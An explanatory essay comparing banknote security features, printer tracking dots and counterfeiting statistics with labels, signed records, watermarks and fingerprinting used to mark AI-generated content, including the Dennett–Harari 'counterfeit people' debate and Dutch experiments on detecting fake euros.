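# What banknote security and printer tracking codes teach about marking AI content

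## Marks of origin on banknotes, printed pages and AI output

A mark of origin is something a maker adds to an object or file to show where it came from. Central banks put such marks on banknotes so that people can tell real money from counterfeits. Many colour laser printers hide a code on each page that identifies the printer. AI companies now mark text, images, audio and video that their models generate, partly because EU law has required it since August 2026. Some of these marks are plain to see, but people need a lamp, a sensor or software to detect others. The marks carry information about *provenance*, which means where a thing came from and what people did to it afterwards.

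*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces the watermark to thirteenth-century Italy, where papermakers lowered a wire mesh into wet pulp and the wire left thin places that showed up against the light. They soon used the pattern as a trademark. Digital watermarking, which hides a signal in the words, pixels or sound themselves, arrived in the early 1990s, when owners of digital media wanted to stop unauthorised copying. A film studio could hide a different signal in each copy it sent out, then use the signal in a leaked film to identify whose copy it was.

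### Banknote features

Anyone with the right materials, equipment and expertise can duplicate any banknote, according to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007). Issuers therefore combine many hard-to-obtain materials and processes on a single note. They sort these security features by who checks them.

*Public features* are for people with no equipment. The Bank of Finland's *Recognition of banknotes* advises them to feel the note, tilt it and hold it up to the light, which reveals a portrait in the paper of newer euro notes. *Machine-readable features*, such as a magnetic property, are for the sensors in cash-handling machines. *Forensic features* are for central bank laboratories. Central banks keep the details confidential, but one such feature might be a trace compound that only chemical analysis can find.

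The European Central Bank (ECB) divides users more finely, with a separate category for shop staff, who may have an ultraviolet lamp or a magnifier. *Banknote design for retailers and public* (De Heij, 2010), a study for the Dutch central bank, reports that the ECB proposed six features for the public, two for shop staff, at least four for automatic devices and four to six for central banks' sorting machines in its second series of euro notes. Forensic examination is a further level, listed as level 4 in Reconnaissance's trade glossary, *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features*.

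De Heij uses a calculation from the days of the guilder to explain why banknotes have so many security features. Suppose a counterfeiter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reproducing any one feature well, and the features are statistically independent. The chance of getting three of them right is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, and the Dutch central bank considered such a note safe. But a counterfeiter with a good press and good paper probably has better odds on several features at once, so the features are not fully independent. The real protection is therefore likely to be a good deal weaker than the calculation suggests, though extra layers still help.

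Security features first used by experts also spread to ordinary users. Central banks began using ultraviolet features as a machine-readable check in the 1970s, and shops began checking them around 1985. Counterfeiters, who can buy the same ultraviolet lamps as anyone else, then began copying the features. De Heij describes fake euros whose ultraviolet features look as good as the real ones or better.

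None of these features identifies the person holding the note. The National Research Council lists anonymity among the reasons why people still use cash.

### Tracking dots

Counterfeiting once took skill and money, and was usually done by large operations that police could track. From the 1980s, cheap scanners, printers and graphics software let ordinary people make a few notes occasionally, which made these counterfeiters very hard to trace. *Tracking dots*, also called a machine identification code, address this problem by identifying the printer. They are yellow dots less than a millimetre across, in a pattern that the printer typically repeats over the whole page.

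A team led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, worked out how to read the pattern of yellow dots from one line of Xerox printers. According to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, the pattern encodes the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number. The US Secret Service acknowledged a deal with selected manufacturers. The stated aim was to identify counterfeiters. Some printers may use codes other than yellow dots, but as far as EFF knows, only colour laser and similar machines print tracking codes (*List printers which do or do not display tracking dots*).

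### Four ways to establish where AI content came from

All four ways depend on somebody having prepared in advance, unlike AI detectors that guess from quirks in a finished text or picture. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that such detectors work against AI developers, who are trying to make output that nobody can distinguish from human work. Developers who mark their output instead help detectors identify it.

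A *visible label* is a caption, logo or spoken notice that an AI system made the content. Its appeal is that people can see or hear it without any tools, but it is easy to crop out and easy to imitate. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) want regulators who require visible marks to support one standard design, and they expect people to attack it.

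A *signed record* is digitally signed provenance data that accompanies a file and lets a reader detect later changes. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and users see its records as Content Credentials. Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, explain how one works. A camera or program writes a list of statements about the file, such as who made it, when, and from which earlier images. It adds a cryptographic hash of the pixels, a short code that changes if any pixel does, and signs the list and hash with a secret key. A viewer program then recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

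Reading a signed record therefore requires a file with its record still attached, a viewer program and a list of trusted signers, but no network connection. A valid signature shows that the statements came from the signer and that nobody has altered them since. It does not show that they are true, and Young and colleagues stress that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. The main weakness is that the record is attached to the picture rather than part of it, so users and platforms can easily remove it without damaging the picture.

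A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive when a platform discards the record. Reading it requires a detector and, in most designs for AI output, a secret key. The detector calculates how likely a signal this strong would be in content with no watermark, and reports a mark if that probability is low enough. A report of a mark where there is none is a *false positive*. A watermark can be stronger when the model has more freedom in generating the content. A picture leaves far more details open than a sentence does, and a story typically leaves more open than computer code. Susser and colleagues therefore expect weaker watermarks in text than in images, audio or video.

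The *payload*, the amount of information a mark carries, is also small. Collomosse and Parsons put it at a few hundred bits for a typical image watermark, and they show how damage reduces the usable part. If the detector misreads 4 bits in every 100, error correction needs 28 of the 100, which leaves 72. Those 72 bits allow 2⁷² different identifiers, about 5 × 10²¹, which is plenty for numbering pictures, but they are far too few to hold a full provenance record. Robust watermarks also have no room for a digital signature. Collomosse and Parsons therefore use the watermark as a pointer to a record in a repository.

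In *fingerprint matching*, a company computes a compact description of each image, stores it, and later compares unknown images with the stored descriptions. This adds nothing to the image itself. Adobe does this for many millions of images a day from its Firefly generator. The descriptions have to tolerate resizing and recompression, so the matching is inexact, and Adobe uses a second neural network to reject false matches. An AI provider can also keep searchable logs of its output. With either method, checking where content came from requires access to the stored records and the cooperation of whoever keeps them.

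Fingerprinting adds no mark to an image, so there is nothing to strip out, but also nothing to show that a search is worthwhile. To check a whole web page, a browser would have to send a query for every picture without a record. Collomosse and Parsons consider this a privacy problem as well as a practical one. Young and colleagues do not think fingerprinting can give the high-confidence results they want to show the public, and would reserve it for manual forensic work.

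*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that cropping, recompression, editing and republication weaken each kind of link differently. This is a good reason to combine them. In Collomosse and Parsons's design, when a picture has lost its record, a browser reads an identifier from the picture's watermark, uses it to fetch the record, and then compares the picture with a fingerprint stored in the record. If somebody has copied the watermark onto an unrelated picture, the comparison should fail. Young and colleagues also favour linking signed records to watermarks.

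### What a cheat wants from each mark

Security features on a banknote show that it is genuine, so a counterfeiter wants to forge them and would gain nothing by removing them from a real note. An AI mark shows that content is synthetic, so a person passing off a generated picture as a photograph wants to remove it. The design requirement, according to Susser and colleagues, is that a traditional watermark should be difficult to forge and an AI watermark difficult to remove. They call AI watermarks functionally opposite to digital signatures, because a signature should break when someone alters the document, while an AI watermark should survive alteration.

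Forgery still matters for AI marks. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. For example, an AI watermark added to real footage of a politician taking a bribe could help the politician dismiss it as fake.

A signed record from a camera works like a banknote security feature. It marks a photograph as genuine, so a cheat wants one for a fake. Young and colleagues warn that a conventional offline camera cannot give high confidence in such records, and that the device needs a secure enclave, a protected area of its hardware, before anyone should rely heavily on what it signs. Printer tracking dots instead identify the source of a page, whether it is a church newsletter or a forged banknote.

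| Mark | What it shows | What a cheat usually wants | What its absence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote feature | The note is genuine | To forge it | A counterfeit |
| Signed record from a camera | The photograph came from that camera | To forge it | Little, while many real photographs have none |
| AI label or watermark | An AI system made the content | To remove it, or sometimes to forge it on a real photograph | Little, since human work and unmarked AI output both lack it |
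| Tracking dots | Which printer made the page | To remove them, or make them point to another printer | Little, since many printers add none |

AI marks differ most from banknotes in the right-hand column. A shopkeeper can refuse a note that lacks its security features because every genuine note has them, but nobody can refuse every picture that lacks an AI mark. Susser and colleagues see the same difficulty with signed records. Deterring people from stripping the records would require viewers to treat a missing one as grounds for suspicion, which only makes sense if all content carries one, synthetic or not.

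### Counterfeit money and "counterfeit people"

In April 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *The Economist* that democracy ends if people cannot tell whether they are talking with a human or an AI. The first regulation he wanted was to "make it mandatory for AI to disclose that it is an AI" (extracts in Bownds, 2023, *Yuval Harari's vision of the end of human history*). In May the philosopher Daniel Dennett took up that demand in *The Atlantic* and proposed enforcing it by treating "counterfeit people" much as states treat counterfeit money.

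Dennett argued that counterfeiting is a serious crime because it undermines the trust society depends on, and that AI now lets anybody make digital people who can pass for real ones. He thought these fakes were hard to resist because even experts tend to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person. If the fakes distract and manipulate voters, those voters cannot give the informed consent that democracy needs. Dennett therefore wanted the law to ban both making counterfeit people and passing them along. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* also quotes his call for "horrific penalties" for disabling watermarks, and for making companies liable for any misuse of their products.

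Dennett's technical model was the EURion constellation, an anti-copying pattern on many of the world's banknotes. He thought computer scientists could build something similar for AI if makers of phones, computers and televisions installed software to warn users of a fake. He did not promise that this would solve the problem completely. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Wadler, 2023) calls the success against counterfeit money "limited but impressive", good enough to keep fake money "merely in the nuisance category for most of us".

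Harari also made the comparison with money, at a UN summit that July. *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’ for letting A.I. bots* (Mollman, 2023) reports his proposal of 20 years in jail for people who create fake humans or who allow them on their platforms without effective countermeasures. His ban is narrower than Dennett's, since he did not object to an AI doctor as long as patients know it is not human.

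As the table shows, the EURion pattern is on genuine notes, whereas Dennett's watermark would go on the fakes, which weakens the analogy. His watermark relies on whoever makes the fake to mark it. That can work when an AI company adds the watermark and the cheat is only its customer, but not when the cheat runs an unmarked model. A counterfeit person may also communicate mostly in text, where watermarks are weakest.

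The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who had commented on Dennett's draft, disputes Dennett's history in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023). He doubts that counterfeit money did much harm to society. In his account, it harmed the sovereign, who insisted on collecting taxes in the currency he paid out, and in many periods it even helped trade when gold and silver were short. Schliesser still takes the AI risk seriously, but he worries that fear of deception will lead governments to overreact and build a surveillance society to keep fake people out.

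A reader, Tim Worstall, replied that these were two different crimes, since base-metal coins destroyed confidence in money, while good coins made outside the royal mint only cost the king revenue. Schliesser accepted the distinction as fair, and it weakens the historical objection, because a bot posing as a human looks more like the base-metal coin. But the warning about surveillance does not depend on the history of coinage. Tracking dots are meant to catch counterfeiters, but they also identify the printers of people who have never counterfeited anything. Dennett's proposal still has supporters. Three years after the essay, the AI critic Gary Marcus called for such a law in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*.

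### Four questions for any mark

"Limited but impressive" is a judgement about results, which evidence can support or contradict. The same questions apply to a hologram, a page of yellow dots and a watermark in a video.

*Removal* means making a mark unreadable while keeping the content usable. *Robustness* is how well a mark survives attempts to remove it and ordinary handling.

*Forgery* means giving content a mark that its supposed source did not put there. A mark can be hard to remove but easy to forge, or the reverse, so testing only removal doesn't show whether someone could add the mark to a real photograph to make it look AI-generated.

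Under *public detection*, anyone can check for the mark, as anyone can hold a banknote up to the light. AI companies have reasons to hesitate before offering this. Susser and colleagues explain that in most current designs the generator and the detector use the same key, so anyone with the detector can also forge the mark. A company can instead keep the key and check content on request, but enough requests may still help someone work out how to evade detection.

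Marks of origin differ in whom they can expose. A banknote's hologram exposes nobody, while a printer's tracking dots can lead to its owner. A watermark in an AI-generated image or video can hold enough data to identify the account that generated it, and because the watermark is hidden, the account holder cannot tell by looking whether it does.

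## Counterfeit statistics: how layered banknote features have performed

Central banks design notes to resist forgery and have counted the fakes they find for decades. No AI mark has as long a record against people who can profit from defeating it. The usual measure of counterfeiting is the number of fakes found each year per million genuine notes in circulation. Security features affect that number, but so do police work, how people use cash and the share of fakes that nobody notices.

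### The euro since 2002

Central banks found about 20 fakes per million genuine euro notes in 2002, the year the notes came into use, according to the ECB's *Biannual information on the counterfeiting of the euro*. They removed only 21,965 fakes in the first half of the year and 145,153 in the second. The ECB attributed the low first-half figure to the currency's newness, information campaigns and close public scrutiny of the notes.

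Mitchell's *Low Levels of Euro Counterfeiting for 2022* reports that the rate peaked at 64 in 2009. It had fallen to 17 by 2020, according to AFP's *Proportion of fake euro notes seized at record low* (2021). The figures for 2021 to 2023 are in Agence Europe's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes detected remains very low*, and the ECB has since announced 18 for 2024 and 14 for 2025.

| Year | Fakes withdrawn | Per million genuine notes |
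|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 167,000 | about 20 |
| 2009 | 860,000 | 64 |
| 2010 | 751,000 | about 55 (estimate) |
| 2015 | 899,000 | about 50 (estimate) |
| 2020 | 460,000 | 17 |
| 2021 | 347,000 | 12 |
| 2022 | 376,000 | 13 |
| 2023 | 467,000 | 16 |
| 2024 | 554,000 | 18 |
| 2025 | 444,000 | 14 |

The two estimates divide the ECB's counts by its figures for notes in circulation, so they are only rough.

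The counterfeiting rate tripled between 2002 and 2009 while the notes kept the same features. The number of fakes rose quickly towards the end of that period, from 561,000 in 2007 to 860,000 in 2009, based on the half-yearly counts in the ECB's *Biannual information on euro banknote counterfeiting* (2010). The total then fell by 13% in 2010, according to the ECB's *Biannual information on euro banknote counterfeiting* (2011), well before the first redesigned note appeared in 2013. The rate therefore varied from 20 to 64 fakes per million with the same set of features.

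The ECB introduced its second series one denomination at a time, ending with the €100 and €200 notes in 2019. Mitchell links a steeper fall in counterfeits from 2015 onwards to these notes, and the timing fits. A new €20 note came out in November 2015, according to the ECB's *Euro banknote counterfeiting declines slightly in second half of 2015* (2016). The ECB's *Euro banknote counterfeiting at historically low level in 2021* (2022) records that the yearly count then dropped from 899,000 to 684,000 in 2016 and reached 559,000 by 2019. But counterfeits had jumped from 331,000 in the first half of 2014 to 507,000 in the second, so some of the later fall could be a return to more usual levels.

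The rate also makes the improvement look larger than it was. From 2009 to 2025 the rate fell by 78%, but the number of fakes found fell by only 48%, because there are now far more genuine notes. If circulation had stayed at its late-2009 level of 12.8 billion notes, the fakes found in 2025 would come to about 35 per million instead of 14. Many of the extra notes may be held as savings. If so, part of the fall in the rate does not reflect a lower chance of a shopkeeper being handed a fake.

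The fall in counterfeits in 2025 is hard to credit to security features. Nearly three-quarters of it came from the €20 note. Fakes of that note fell from about 199,000, or 36% of the total, in the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes continues to be low in 2024* (2025) to about 120,000, or 27%, in its *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). Fakes of the €50 note stayed close to 240,000. Neither note changed its design between the two years, so the drop in fake €20 notes must have had another cause.

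The ECB adds that most fakes have no security features, or only very poor imitations of them. Their makers were relying on people not to look, rather than on successfully copying the features. This finding does not show how often people do look.

Counterfeiting trends can also move in opposite directions in neighbouring countries. Germany's central bank reported that the risk of being handed a fake euro note fell in the first half of 2026 (Rhein-Zeitung, *Bundesbank*, 2026). Denmark, which has its own currency, recorded more counterfeit-money cases in the same six months than in all of 2025 (Rønn, *Kontanter er populære*, 2026).

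### Canada's surge and recovery

In December 1989 the Bank of Canada put a colour-shifting patch on its $50 note. Colour copiers and scanners could not reproduce the shift, and the patch protected the high-value notes for most of the 1990s, according to the Bank of Canada's *The Canadian Journey* (2010). The same series had hidden features that block copying and scanning on machines that can detect them, but such machines took some time to become common.

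The protection then failed, and people passed 552,700 fake Canadian notes in 2004, more than four times as many as in 2001. A fake counts as passed if someone spent it before anyone caught it. Sources disagree on the rate. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, put it at 470 fakes per million notes in 2004, while the National Research Council gives 1,000 per million for about the same period, citing a presentation by the banknote printer De La Rue.

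Even at the higher rate, only one note in a thousand was fake, yet shops reacted strongly. The council reports that when fake $100 notes reached 300 per million, as many as 11% of merchants stopped accepting $100 notes, including genuine ones. According to a Canadian news report quoted in The E-Sylum's *New Canadian $100 Circulates* (2004), many retailers were routinely refusing the notes when the central bank issued a replacement in March 2004. The new note had a metallic holographic stripe, a watermarked portrait and a see-through number.

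Canada's counterfeiting rate fell from 326 per million in 2005 to 221 in 2006, according to the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006*, and the bank was aiming for fewer than 100 by 2009. The bank gave most of the credit to the more secure notes and to police, who had broken up several counterfeiting operations, but also mentioned stricter courts and better checking by retailers. The RCMP, which put the rate at 133 in July 2007, said only that the drop coincided with the new notes. By 2010 the rate was 35, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020).

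The rate fell by more than 90% in six years, but the new notes, police work, tougher courts and retailer training overlapped, so we can't tell from the counts alone how much each contributed. Some separate evidence supports the training. The National Research Council cites a Bank of Canada presentation reporting that education had sharply reduced the number of fakes that cash handlers accepted. It also cites Canadian studies in which individuals and businesses detected 78% of counterfeits.

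Canada began switching from paper to polymer notes in 2011. The number of passed fakes fell by 74% in 2015, and Coin World's *Canada's use of polymer for notes thwarts forgers* (2016) relays a broadcaster's report crediting the new material. The timing does not fit this explanation perfectly, since the first polymer notes had been out for about four years. But many of the fakes still arriving in December 2015 were copies of the older paper notes. This is better evidence that the new features deterred counterfeiting than the fall itself, because the old and new notes circulated at the same time, under the same police and courts, and counterfeiters still often chose to copy the old ones.

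The RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* shows that the fall did not last. The number of fakes passed rose from 16,445 in 2015 to 33,732 in 2019, fell to 15,332 in 2022 and rose again to 42,204 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional, but it is 88% higher than the year before, and police seizures more than tripled to 154,622 notes. The central bank's ceiling is 30 fakes per million genuine notes, and the rate was 7 in 2021, according to Blue Line's *Counterfeit currency*. If the number of genuine notes were the same as in 2021, the 2025 rate would be about 17 per million. That is well below the ceiling but a large rise for notes that had worked well a few years earlier.

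### Who makes counterfeit dollars

For the United States, the National Research Council's 2007 study looks at the counterfeiters as well as the counts. It sorts them into five classes by their tools and methods:

- *Primitive* counterfeiters work by hand, without digital tools, and have very little impact.
- *Opportunists* use ordinary home-office equipment. They are typically young, with a median age of perhaps 18, and they make a few notes at a time, which they or their friends spend.
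- *Petty criminals* use the same equipment with some special materials, and they counterfeit repeatedly, often for years.
- *Professional criminals* often have training in printing and belong to a larger group that can distribute fakes in quantity.
- *State-sponsored* counterfeiters have access to all the materials and processes that a government printer uses.

The council also obtained Secret Service figures for fiscal 2005, broken down by production method. The table below combines the domestic and foreign amounts. The last column is the part of the known total that police seized before anyone could spend it.

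| Production method | Main class of counterfeiter | Passed ($ million) | Seized ($ million) | Seized share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink-jet printing | Opportunist, petty criminal | 29.2 | 6.6 | 18% |
| Electrophotography (laser printers and copiers) | Opportunist, petty criminal | 2.2 | 0.8 | 26% |
| Offset press, domestic | Professional | 2.3 | 8.8 | 79% |
| Offset press, foreign | Professional | 22.0 | 13.3 | 38% |
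| Intaglio press (engraved plates), foreign | State-sponsored | 5.3 | 5.6 | 51% |
| Total | | 61.0 | 35.0 | 36% |

Police did best against counterfeiters using domestic printing presses and worst against those using ink-jet printers. Professional counterfeiters have to store their notes, which gives investigators time to find them. The Secret Service also groups recovered fakes by traits that point to their source, which works much better against one large operation than against thousands of tiny ones.

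Fakes made with digital equipment rose from less than 1% of those detected in the United States in 1995 to 54% in 2005. Yet the value of fakes passed in the country stayed roughly constant, usually at $40 million to $50 million a year, although it reached $56 million in fiscal 2005. Home printing seems to have replaced older kinds of counterfeiting more than it added to the total. All the counterfeit dollars passed worldwide in 2005 came to less than 0.01% of the value in circulation.

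The council judged that the features on US notes at the time were useful against small-scale counterfeiters but did not significantly deter professionals or states. It relied on police to find the professionals' stockpiles.

### Supernotes

The hardest test of US banknotes came from *supernotes*, counterfeit $100 notes that copied nearly all the security features of real ones. The council reports that the US government had confirmed its suspicion of North Korean involvement. Press reports put the amount passed since 1989 at more than $45 million.

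According to the council, supernotes would fool most people who handle cash and even some machines, but the Federal Reserve and the Secret Service could still identify them. The Federal Reserve's sorting machines use a proprietary reader that senses a wide range of features, including ones that the public never checks. Even so, the first to detect a supernote was an experienced cash handler, who noticed that it felt wrong.

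Supernotes are the best case for layered features in the US record. An attacker with a state's resources got past most of the checks, but the remaining ones were enough to identify the notes. This also supports keeping some checks secret, although then only the issuer can run them. But the claim that the authorities could identify supernotes covers only the ones they had found. These statistics cannot rule out a perfect copy, because it would not be counted in them.

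### Following a fake through circulation

The council's *flow model* treats counterfeiting as a sequence. Counterfeiters produce notes, sometimes stockpile them, and then try to pass them. A note that is passed successfully enters circulation, where it may change hands several times before a recipient or a bank removes it. An earlier National Research Council study pairs each stage with a response. Hard-to-imitate features deter production, police seize stockpiles, public education and machine checks interrupt passing, and the banking system removes the notes that get through.

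Each kind of feature works at a different stage. Public features mostly affect whether a shopkeeper accepts a note. Machine-readable features matter most once the note reaches a bank, where counting and sorting machines are close to perfect at identifying fakes, according to the National Research Council. Forensic features help investigators link notes to a common source and find the counterfeiters.

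A simplified example, purely as an illustration, shows why it helps to act at more than one stage. Suppose counterfeiters make 1,000 attempts a month to spend a fake note, people accept 60% of them, and each accepted fake stays in circulation for two months. Once the numbers settle down, the fakes in use come to

1,000 × 0.6 × 2 = 1,200.

The number falls to 600 if either better public features halve the acceptance rate to 30% or better bank machines halve the time in circulation to one month. Doing both reduces it to 300, because their effects multiply.

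Real improvements would not simply multiply as they do in the example, which ignores two effects. People can reject a fake each time someone tries to spend it, so a good public feature also shortens the time a fake stays in use, and halving the acceptance rate could help more than the example suggests. But the fakes that people still accept will tend to be the good ones, which probably stay in use longer too. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

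The council compares two features using made-up numbers. Feature A is easy to imitate but easy to check, so it deters only 10% of attempts to make fakes but stops 90% of attempts to pass them. Feature B is hard to imitate and hard to check, so it deters 90% of attempts to make fakes but stops only 10% of attempts to pass them. Simply adding the scores would rate the two features equally. Both also let 9% of potential fakes through the first sale (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B).

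Yet in the model Feature B leaves three times as much counterfeit money in circulation. Nine out of ten later attempts to spend a fake also fail with Feature A, so the note soon drops out of circulation, while nine out of ten succeed with Feature B. The comparison favours marks that anyone can check, as long as people check them at the assumed rate.

The National Research Council said that nobody should use this version of its model to make policy decisions, since most of the quantities were unknown and would have to be estimated from field data or experiments. It used the model mainly to decide what to look for in a feature. When its committee tried to give each proposed feature a single score, nearly all of them came out the same, because every feature was good at some things but not others. The committee therefore kept a feature only if it was excellent against at least one class of counterfeiter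 and easy for at least one type of cash handler to check. That is a sensible reason to use several features together, but it is based on expert judgement rather than measurement.

### How much credit the features deserve

All these counts leave out the fakes that nobody finds. The Secret Service estimated that the amount of counterfeit currency in circulation was up to five times what it recovered each year. People who find a fake also have good reasons not to report it, since they lose its value without compensation and may have to spend time answering questions. Shop machines usually return a suspicious note to the customer, and no one records the rejection.

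The undercount matters more because the share of fakes it misses probably changes from year to year. If banks used more machines to check notes, for example, they would find more fakes and the count would rise, even though fewer fakes were left in circulation. A new fake that fooled everybody would lower the count while more fakes stayed in circulation.

Police work also affects counterfeiting figures. Seizures of counterfeit dollars abroad fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005. US notes gained new features over those years, but the National Research Council attributes the fall to the closure of large counterfeiting operations, particularly in Colombia, and to diplomatic efforts that curtailed others in Bulgaria. That seems right, since the features of the time did little to stop professionals.

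Seizure figures are hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the study, the council treats a high value of seizures relative to passed notes as a sign of effective policing, but here it treats falling seizures as that sign. Both readings can be correct, but then almost any figure would count as good news. Enforcement also still affects the euro figures. In September 2026, Europol broke up an international euro-forging network linked to the Camorra, a Naples-based mafia, according to Euronews' *Cios dla Camorry. Europol rozbija międzynarodową siatkę* (2026). A fall in counterfeits next year would therefore not show that a new hologram had worked.

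Counterfeiting also depends on how much people use cash, because fewer cash sales give counterfeiters fewer chances to spend a fake, however good or bad the note's security features are. The euro rate reached its low of 12 in 2021, during the pandemic, and Mitchell attributes the next year's rise to the recovery in economic activity and cash spending. Canada's passed fakes fell by 44% in 2020 and later rose again.

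Comparisons between countries do not show that more security features lead to fewer counterfeits. The National Research Council gives counterfeiting rates of 5 per million notes for the dollar, 65 for the euro, 160 for the British pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar. It also says that some foreign notes had more features than US notes. The dollar's average is low partly because it includes a huge number of $1 notes, which few people copy. But even the $100 note's rate, about 30 per million, was lower than the other currencies' averages.

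Central Banking's *Watermarks and intaglio printing remain top security features* also reports, from its 2020 survey of central banks, that adding security features does not necessarily reduce counterfeiting. Just under 95% of respondents used intaglio printing, the raised print made from engraved plates, and 91% used watermarks. Only 34 currency managers answered that part of the survey, so it is weak evidence about the effect of any feature. Causation may also run the other way, since a country with a counterfeiting problem has more reason to add features. The finding is still plausible because people may notice none of the features on a crowded note, as the National Research Council warned. The council also complained that there was no comprehensive, rigorous evidence on how well individual features work.

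The long-run figures suggest that countries combining good notes with police work, bank machines and some public training can keep counterfeiting to a few dozen fakes per million notes or fewer, and can recover from a surge. How much the security features contribute is unknown, so the euro's rate of 14 per million can't be attributed to its holograms alone.

### The redesign cycle

Security features also become less effective as copying technology improves. The colour-shifting patch on Canadian notes worked for most of a decade, and Canada then replaced its notes in 2004 and again from 2011. The banknote specialist Heinonen calls the contest between issuers and counterfeiters "an unending race" in *Are central banks ahead of banknote counterfeiters?*

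The National Research Council thought the United States had to improve its banknotes faster, because small counterfeiters were gaining the abilities of professionals and the internet helped all of them share what they learned. The council proposed developing new features in four phases: sketching the idea, showing that it can work, proving it in test notes, and preparing for full production. The second phase includes adversarial analysis, in which the developers study how easily someone could imitate the feature and how easily its intended users could detect it. The council expected the simplest new features to take three to four years and the more ambitious ones up to seven, with radical changes to the note taking even longer.

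When a central bank issues a new note, the machines that check notes must also be adapted. In 2015 the ECB was still helping manufacturers do this as it launched the new €20 note, and it told owners of machines that rejected the note to contact their suppliers. According to the earlier National Research Council study, each change of this kind could give astute counterfeiters a window of opportunity.

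The United States has never recalled or cancelled any of its currency, so a counterfeiter can ignore the latest design and copy an earlier one, as many did in Canada. A redesign is fully effective only once the older notes are rare enough to look suspicious. AI companies can change a watermark much faster than a central bank can change a banknote, but the pictures they have already released keep the old watermark. If somebody learns to forge it, the company must either keep accepting a mark it can no longer trust or stop recognising its own earlier pictures.

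## Experiments on whether people check banknotes and AI labels

The makers of crude fake euros rely on people not looking closely, and Dutch research suggests that people usually don't. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2020) cites a 2019 survey in which 70% of Dutch respondents said they had not deliberately checked a banknote in the past five years. According to *A Counterfeit banknote can be recognised in a second* (2020), from the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), people don't check because fakes are rare and because they trust the notes they get from cash machines and shops. They are more likely to check if they have been caught out by a fake before, are buying from a private seller or notice that a note feels odd.

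Many people also do not know what to look for. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2021) reports that 69% of the Dutch public know that euro notes have a watermark, but only 6% know what picture it shows. The hologram is mentioned by 39%, and the colour-changing emerald number by 2%.

Shops have more reason to check than the public does. According to de Heij, a retailer takes in about 120 notes a day, while a member of the public receives one or two. But the retailer's check must take less than two seconds and not start a discussion with the customer. The National Research Council likewise wanted features that a cashier can check inconspicuously, because looking suspicious of a customer is not socially acceptable. De Heij asks whether central banks have been designing features for the wrong people, since they can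 choose from over 50 features for the public and only about 20 for retailers.

Cashiers check banknotes more often than customers do. DNB sent two mystery shoppers to 30 shops with genuine notes it had altered to seem suspicious, and about half the retailers checked notes with their fingertips.

### Clean notes, worn notes and false alarms

In 2014 and 2015 the Dutch and German central banks gave 250 consumers and 261 cashiers a set of 200 euro notes each, including 20 counterfeits from circulation, and asked them to pick out the fakes. About half the participants had clean notes, and the rest had notes roughly twice as soiled. *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?* (van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. The *hit rate* is the share of fakes that people called fake, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of genuine notes they called fake.

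| Group | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Average time per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 consumers | 79% | 8.3% | 6.3 seconds |
| 261 cashiers | 88% | 4.8% | 5.0 seconds |

Despite these hit rates, the false alarm rates would be unworkable in a shop. Consumers rejected 15 genuine notes for every 16 fakes they found, in a set where a tenth of the notes were fake. If a million notes included 14 fakes, roughly the euro's rate in 2025, consumers with the same error rates would find 11 of the fakes and reject about 83,000 genuine notes. Even at the cashiers' lower false alarm rate, a shop taking 120 notes a day would reject five or six genuine ones.

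No shop could work like that, so cashiers must be much slower to call a note fake at the till than they were in the test. They probably miss more fakes as a result. Psychologists describe this trade-off by separating *sensitivity*, how well someone can tell fakes from genuine notes, from *bias*, how ready they are to say "fake". The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

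where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A score of 0 means guessing, and the researchers treat 1.25 as reasonably good. Cashiers averaged 3.06 and consumers 2.51.

This formula can also estimate how many fakes people would catch if they were more cautious about rejecting notes. A cashier with a d′ of 3.06 who wrongly rejected only one genuine note in 10,000 would catch about a quarter of fakes, compared with 88% before. This estimate is rough because it assumes the bell curve is accurate at its far edge, but it suggests that much of the high hit rate came from participants' readiness to say "fake".

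The difference between sensitivity and bias also explains the experiment's main result. Neither cashiers nor consumers were better at telling fakes from genuine notes in the clean sets, although central banks often argue that fakes are easier to spot when the notes in circulation are clean. Cashiers found 4.4 percentage points more fakes in the clean sets, but false alarms were also 1.5 points higher. The difference in fakes found by consumers was not statistically significant. Small oddities stand out more among clean notes, which seems to have made people more suspicious of all the notes. An earlier Canadian experiment also found more false alarms in clean sets and no improvement in detection.

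Participants were also more likely to mistake a genuine note for a fake if it looked brand new. They did so 14.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for genuine notes overall.

Detection rates also varied widely between types of fake. Participants caught 96.5% of the easiest type, a photocopied €20 note, but only 73.5% of the hardest, a printed €50 note. People over 60 caught fewer than half of those €50 notes. The central banks suggest aiming information campaigns at older people, who also use cash more. That seems sensible, although a campaign that only made people more suspicious would also lead them to mistake more genuine notes for fakes.

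### Sight, touch and training

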